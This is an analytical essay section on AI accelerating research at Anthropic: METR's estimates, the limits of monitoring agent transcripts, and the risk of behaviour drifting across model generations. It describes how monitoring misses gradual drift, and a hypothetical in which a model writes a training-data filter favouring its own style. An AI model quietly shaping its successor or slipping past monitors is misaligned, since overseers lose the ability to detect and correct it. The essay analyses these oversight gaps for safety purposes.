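Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Relying on a model as the judge is a weakness this method shares with self-training. If newer Claude models rate automation more generously than older ones, some of the rise from under 1% to 26% could come from the change in judge. A small bias couldn't explain a rise that large, but the exact figure deserves some caution.

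*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

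The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

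METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### How AI-led research differs from a self-rewarding loop

In a self-rewarding loop, the model's grades directly determine what its next version learns. When Claude helps with research, much of what it produces is code, experiments and analysis. Researchers can run the code and test the resulting model before they rely on either. A model generation also takes far longer than a round in most of the published experiments, and people decide whether to train and release the next one. We can therefore learn little about this process from a three-round study of self-judged answers, whether its results were good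 or bad.

A model could still influence its successor less directly. In a hypothetical case, a Claude model writes the program that filters training data, and the program slightly favours answers that resemble the model's own. The next model would then learn from a biased selection, even though nobody had asked its predecessor to grade anything. The program might pass all its tests, so people need to check more than whether research software runs.

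Human oversight exists but is limited in places. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and its real-time monitoring blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Human reviewers get the roughly 50 with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Staff also see Claude's work in the ordinary course of supervising it.

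This kind of monitoring is better at catching dangerous actions than drift. An attempt to delete a database stands out in a single transcript. But if a model has become slightly more lenient when it evaluates other models, thousands of its transcripts may each look acceptable, and none would be among the 50 most urgent. Reviewers would have to compare work from different generations to see the change.

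### What is not public about drift between generations

None of Anthropic's three measurements tracks whether Claude's behaviour changes across generations. A company could report accurate figures for automation, oversight and computing power while its models slowly became less candid. Anthropic tests the behaviour of new models before release, but if it compares each model mainly with its predecessor, small losses could accumulate, as they did in the medical software that Feng and colleagues simulated.

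METR's central estimate is about how fast capabilities improve, so it doesn't fill this gap. METR received internal data that included training metrics, benchmark scores, computing budgets and forecasts, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

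Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk also concerns speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company counts the threshold as met when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Measuring speed can show that people will have less time to examine each generation, but not whether the generations are drifting.

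Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like the three Anthropic has published. This access might also let them run the same behavioural tests on several generations of Claude, including models the public has never used.
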